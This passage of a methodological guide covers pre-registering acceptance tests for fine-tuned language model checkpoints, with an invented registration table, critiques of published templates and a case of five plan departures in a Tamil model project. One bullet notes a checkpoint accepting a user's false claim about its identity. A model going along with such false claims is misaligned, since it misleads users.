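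Early looks help less when a release depends on guarded measures. After 400 pairs, a checkpoint exactly as safe as the base policy would pass all three measures with 3-point margins only about a third of the time, even with ordinary thresholds. The illustrative team therefore plans a single look at the end. A team with much larger test sets, or with one condition that matters far more than the rest, would benefit more from planned early looks.

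### After the decision

If the checkpoint passes, the team can release it, but its measured win rate will tend to be too high because only high results pass. A checkpoint with a true win rate of 52.5 per cent passes 36 per cent of the time, and its measured win rate when it passes averages about 54 per cent. The team needs another sample to publish an unbiased figure.

With a false-acceptance rate of 2.5 per cent, more than 2.5 per cent of accepted checkpoints can be no better than the base policy. Suppose one candidate in ten has a true win rate of 55 per cent and the others are no better than the base policy. If acceptance depended on the win rate alone, about 20 per cent of the accepted candidates would be no better. A team that tests many weak ideas should therefore trust a single pass less than a team that tests a few strong ones.

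If the checkpoint fails, the base policy stays in service and the team has used up the acceptance set. The team can't add 500 prompts after an inconclusive result to try to reach significance, unless the plan provided for a larger sample and adjusted the thresholds. It reports the win rate, the guarded measures, their intervals and the decision, just as it would after a pass. It can then read the prompts and use them to improve the next policy. If a planned early stop left some batches unopened, those prompts remain valid for a new test, provided none shares a source with an opened prompt.

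The next attempt needs new prompts and its own plan. Fresh data make each test valid, but don't limit the chance of an error across many tests. If a team submits ten useless checkpoints and tests each on a new acceptance set, there is a 22 per cent chance that at least one will pass on the win rate. Zhang and colleagues suggest dividing a total error allowance over the planned attempts. The team could allow 1.25 per cent for the first attempt, half that for the second, and so on, so that the total never exceeds 2.5 per cent.

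Small permitted declines can also add up over successive releases. Five releases that each lower an assistant's safety score by 2 points could all pass a test that allows a 3-point drop, leaving the score 10 points below the original. A team that releases often should compare each new checkpoint with a fixed early version as well as with the current one.

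## Writing the plan down and reporting departures from it

The illustrative team has now made dozens of decisions, from how to split its prompts to when to accept a checkpoint. Other people have no reason to trust these decisions unless they can see that the team made them before it had results. The team therefore registers its plan, which means writing the decisions down and having an outside service record the date.

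It can't register everything at once, because the reward model has no hash until somebody has trained it. The team files four entries:

1. before graders label any pairs
2. after freezing the reward model, and before training the policy
3. as it saves each registered checkpoint, before anyone scores it
4. before the custodian opens the acceptance set

The values below are invented, like the rest of the example, and the hashes are shortened.

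| Field | Registered value | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | Graders prefer the chosen checkpoint's answers to the base policy's on new prompts from the same source | 1 |
| Splits | 5,000 reward-model training, 500 validation, 2,500 policy optimisation, 500 selection, 500 diagnostic, 1,000 acceptance; linked prompts stay together | 1 |
| Starting hashes | Base policy 91c4…; prompt lists 5d07…; acceptance rubric e2b8… | 1 |
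| Graders | Acceptance graders do no other work in the experiment | 1 |
| Acceptance rule | Accept if the 95% interval for the win rate is wholly above 50% and the results rule out a decline of more than 3 points on each of three measures: unsafe answers, serious factual errors, needless refusals. Reject if the interval is wholly below 55% or a measure has clearly worsened by more than 3 points. Otherwise inconclusive | 1 |
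| Acceptance analysis | 1,000 blind human comparisons; a tie counts as half a win; standard errors grouped by source; one look | 1 |
| Frozen reward | Weights, tokenizer and input template 7be2…; 75% accuracy on validation pairs | 2 |
| Pilot history | Best-of-n on 100 policy-optimisation prompts, 752 human judgements, best gold score at n = 64; two discarded drafts of the training rubric | 2 |
| Optimisation levels | First checkpoint to reach 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 nats per response | 2 |
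| Seeds | 11, 12 and 13, all reported | 2 |
| Stopping rule | 32 nats or step 1,500; earlier only if the gold score has fallen at three consecutive levels and is at least 5 points below its peak | 2 |
| Selection rule | Earliest level within 2 points of the best three-seed average, then the best seed at that level | 2 |
| Diagnostics | Proxy and gold scores for the base policy and all checkpoints, by prompt type; withhold the candidate if graders prefer the base policy | 2 |
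| If no checkpoint qualifies | Keep the base policy, leave the acceptance set sealed and write a new plan | 2 |
| Checkpoint record | Step, seed, measured KL and weight hash for each | 3 |
| Candidate | 4 nats, seed 12, step 240, hash a60f… | 4 |

### Time stamps, amendments and deviations

Registries such as the Open Science Framework (OSF), AsPredicted and Zenodo store a plan and record when they received it. A date in the team's own code repository is weaker evidence, because the team's computer supplies it. *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026) backs up such dates with its evaluation logs, which record the code version each run used. The paper publishes hashes of these logs, so faking the order of events would require fabricating runs lasting several hours.

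The plan's recorded date has to be earlier than the results. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, reports that its plan was registered before the manuscript was posted online, but that order alone wouldn't show that the plan came before the analysis. A team that publishes only a hash of its plan should avoid MD5, the older hash function used in *Located but Not Releasable* (2026), because two different files can be constructed with the same MD5 hash. SHA-256 has no known weakness of this kind.

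*norregel* (2026), a benchmark of numerical values in Norwegian law, reports 13 deviations, including the late publication of its list of models to be tested. Its author published the plan on Zenodo on 16 October 2026 at 16:18 UTC. The model list was supposed to be public before there were any results, but it appeared the next day, after the author had finished the runs and the analysis. Readers can check the date of the plan, but for the model list they have to rely on a local record from before the first run.

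An amendment changes the plan before the data it affects exist, while a deviation is a departure from the plan in force. For example, the custodian might find that 40 acceptance prompts are in a language no grader can read. If neither policy has answered them yet, the team can file an amendment that removes them. If graders have already finished, the team has to report the registered analysis and its decision first. It can then show the result without the 40 prompts, labelled as exploratory.

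Some repairs make the data unusable for a confirmatory test. Under the rules of *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), a study of damage done by AI agents, if the researchers fixed the testing software after a held-out model had run, that model no longer counted as held out. They then had to repeat that part of the study with a replacement model they had named in advance. Similarly, the illustrative team would need new acceptance prompts if it changed the grading procedure after seeing the result.

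Logging every change doesn't guarantee that the original plan had much influence. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026) records 147 amendments, and few readers will check them all. But the paper mentions the amendments that affect a hypothesis where it uses them, which is more helpful than leaving them only in the log.

### Three published templates

The team can base its form on the short template proposed in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023), which is the closest match to the team's four entries. Researchers register the question, outcome, data, measures of success and baselines before training, then register the finished model, including its seeds and settings, before opening the test set.

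One strong argument for registering the outcome comes from a study of how posts spread on social media. A model that predicted whether a post would be shared at least ten times could be almost 100 per cent accurate, mainly because so few posts reached ten shares. A model that predicted the number of shares explained only about 35 per cent of the variation. Researchers who tried both versions could publish the first as a success and never mention the second.

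Hofman and colleagues also had machine-learning researchers use the template in a prediction exercise and interviewed them about it. Several participants might have produced biased performance estimates without the protocol. This is encouraging, but a small interview study can't measure how often registration prevents such errors in ordinary work.

*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, divides an evaluation into six phases: goals, design, project plan, data collection, analysis and review. Evaluators register their plan at the end of the third phase, and at the end of the sixth they add a final report explaining any deviations from it. The protocol also suggests deciding in advance which tests to use for tracking progress during development and which to use for judging the finished model.

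PREP-Eval's analysis phase begins with exploring the data, after which evaluators may adjust the analysis plan. That is reasonable in a study meant to understand a system, but an acceptance test needs to be stricter, because a team that adjusts its acceptance rule after looking at the data no longer knows its false-acceptance rate. The protocol also doesn't cover how to turn results into a deployment decision, so the team has to add that. Carro and colleagues demonstrate PREP-Eval on five existing studies and one hypothetical case, which shows that the protocol can be applied but not that it improves results.

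The template in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) has the most detailed fields for language models. Researchers fill in the exact model version, every prompt word for word, the sampling settings, the limits on retries and the treatment of refusals. They also disclose their pilot history, including how many prompts they tried and whether early results influenced the hypotheses. Trying fifteen prompts isn't misconduct, but readers should know if the registered prompt was the one that gave the expected answer.

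To show how much such choices matter, Vaccaro simulated 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of estimates to move towards a number mentioned beforehand. The versions differed in the model, the system prompt, the question, the size of the anchor, how it was presented and how outliers were treated. Some showed strong anchoring, some showed none, and others showed a strong effect in the opposite direction. A researcher could pick three models that agreed and present them as a robustness check. The range of results somewhat overstates the danger of arbitrary choices, because some of the variation may come from real differences between models and between questions.

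Vaccaro argues that registration matters most where an experiment has many defensible versions that are easy to run. Policy training is too expensive for most teams to repeat dozens of times, but rescoring stored responses with a new judge prompt takes little effort. The fields for the judge, the parser and excluded responses therefore deserve the most care.

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced an initial public draft of official guidance, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. The draft's voluntary practices cover setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. A team that cites the draft should check whether a final version has replaced it. Because the guidance covers automated benchmarks, it is more relevant to the team's regression suite than to its blind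 human comparisons.

### Registering for a model that doesn't exist yet

Registration works best when nobody could have seen the data, but researchers can always test a released language model privately before registering. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose that researchers finalise their procedure on current models, register it together with the kinds of future model that would qualify, and run the confirmatory test on the first qualifying model released afterwards. In the paper's sample of releases, the median wait was about ten days.

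The protocol is meant to prevent p-hacking, in which a researcher tries different analyses until one gives the desired result. Thomas and colleagues tested it on two tasks with known answers. In one, models judged whether 100 peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, and the researchers assumed that none were. In the other, models judged which of two daily food logs had fewer calories, and they should have chosen the later day half the time. The researchers tried 11 configurations of prompt and sampling settings. They counted a configuration as hacked if it labelled at least 3 per cent of reviews as AI-written, or chose the later day at least 53 per cent of the time.

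They registered their own experiment on 25 March 2026, and the first qualifying model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later. Across the two tasks, seven configurations had hacked the previous model, and six of them failed to hack Grok 4.20. Over all 20 models in the study, hacks failed to carry over to the next model in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the food logs.

The low threshold makes the food-log result less impressive. A model guessing at random on 100 pairs would choose the later day at least 53 per cent of the time in 31 per cent of trials. A second random trial would therefore fall below that threshold 69 per cent of the time, close to the 73 per cent that Thomas and colleagues observed. By their calculation, a result needs to reach 59 per cent to be statistically significant, and only two food-log results did. The experiment usefully shows that lucky results seldom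 repeat, but it provides little evidence about prompts that strongly bias a model.

Waiting for a new model wouldn't be enough without committing to a plan beforehand. Grok 4.20 crossed the threshold in 5 of its 22 combinations of task and configuration, so a researcher free to search them would still have found a false effect to report.

The illustrative team already has some of this protection, because its trained policy doesn't exist when it files the second entry. The idea would be more useful to a team claiming that its training method works in general. That team could register the method, then try it on the next open base model to be released.

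### Five departures from a written plan

A good plan can still leave a team with an unwelcome result. Kumaresan, Madhusudhanan and Kezendirane (2026), in *அகரம் / Agaram 2.5B*, describe how this happened while they were building a small Tamil language model. They fine-tuned it on example conversations rather than against a reward model, but they also had to choose a checkpoint and test it on sealed prompts. They list five departures from their written plans:

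- **They continued after a failed test.** A trial of new repair data had to beat a control, and a rerun with three seeds came out 2.2 points below it. The plan required them to stop. They had told users of a public preview that their feedback would improve the model, so they revised the data and trained another round under a new rule. That round failed too.
- **They wrote 100 sealed prompts instead of 200,** because the author writing them ran out of time. They declined to have a language model write the rest, since it would have had to read the sealed prompts.
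- **They chose a training mix without a rule.** They had written none for comparing the small pilot runs, and they settled how to read a later two-seed test after seeing the pilot results.
- **They waived a check.** No checkpoint met every condition for selection. The later ones failed only one item, by accepting a user's false claim that the model had earlier called itself Gemma, the name of a Google model.
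- **They released a model that had not passed the final rule.** It had to beat two earlier versions on the sealed prompts, and it clearly beat only one.

The final rule used net preference, the percentage of a model judge's verdicts that favoured the new model minus the percentage that favoured its opponent. It required at least 10 points against both opponents, with a 95 per cent interval above zero. The new model scored 30 points against the preview version (interval 14.5 to 45.0) and 3 points against the other version (−12.5 to 18.5).

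The missing prompts probably didn't change this outcome. With 200 prompts, a score of 3 would have had an interval of about −8 to 14 and would still have been below 10. Releasing the model may also have been sensible, because the opponent it failed to beat was much worse at translating into Tamil. But the team had not registered a rule allowing better translation to make up for an unclear result in conversation.

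Kumaresan and colleagues disclose all this and limit their claim to an improvement over the preview version. But the abstract gives only the successful comparison, so readers won't learn from it that the joint rule failed.

As the waiver shows, teams are most likely to depart from a plan when every candidate fails, because following the rule would leave them with nothing to release. A single odd item then looks like a technicality. A plan is easier to keep if it covers this case. *Located but Not Releasable* pairs each possible outcome, including the failures, with a conclusion written in advance. The illustrative team's form does the same with its row for when no checkpoint qualifies.

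### Objections to registration

People often object that registration takes too much work. Carro and colleagues reply that it mostly means doing the work earlier, since somebody has to specify the analysis eventually, and that planning can reveal a shortage of data before the team has paid for the experiment. They concede that their protocol may take more resources than the alternatives, and that it doesn't suit very short deadlines or purely exploratory work. For the illustrative team, which needs 9,000 judgements for selection alone, filling in the form adds little work.

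Others worry that a plan will stop researchers from responding to what they find. Carro and colleagues reply that deviations are completely acceptable if the evaluators explain them clearly. This is too generous for an acceptance rule, because an explanation lets readers judge a change but doesn't restore the error rate that the original rule guaranteed.

A plan can also be too vague to restrict anyone. In the template by Hofman and colleagues, the sample answer for the measure of success lists three alternative measures. That is fine as an illustration, but a real plan written this way would let the researcher report whichever looked best. Thomas and colleagues suggest a good standard for choosing models: an outsider reading the plan should be able to tell whether a new release qualifies. The same standard works for every field of the plan.

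Vague rules are easier to find when somebody tries to carry out the plan. *norregel* used language-model agents to audit a locked version of its plan. The agents found an error in the answer key, an exclusion rule that was only a recommendation, hypotheses that nobody could test without asking the author, and answer formats that the scoring program couldn't read. The illustrative team could have the custodian run the registered analysis code on made-up results before the second entry.

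A company may have good reasons to keep its plans confidential, but private registration is harder to defend because the company could file ten plans and reveal only the one that worked. Thomas and colleagues point out that AsPredicted blocks nearly identical submissions and that OSF makes plans public after a set period. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a format for reporting on AI evaluations, includes a question about whether outsiders can verify the registration. A company that can't publish its plan could publish the plan's hash and release the document later, but the hash wouldn't reveal how many other plans existed. In the illustrative experiment, the custodian numbers every plan and opens the acceptance set for only one.

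There is some evidence that registration helps. Vaccaro cites research in psychology and related fields in which registered studies tended to report smaller effects and more null results. But careful researchers may be more likely to register, so registration may not explain all of the difference.

Registering a plan doesn't fix biased graders or unrepresentative prompts, so a team can follow its plan exactly and still accept a worse model. A time stamp also can't prove that the team wrote the plan before running the experiment. Carro and colleagues suggest having outsiders review the plan and require changes, because a team that had secretly finished the experiment would find even small changes hard to make.
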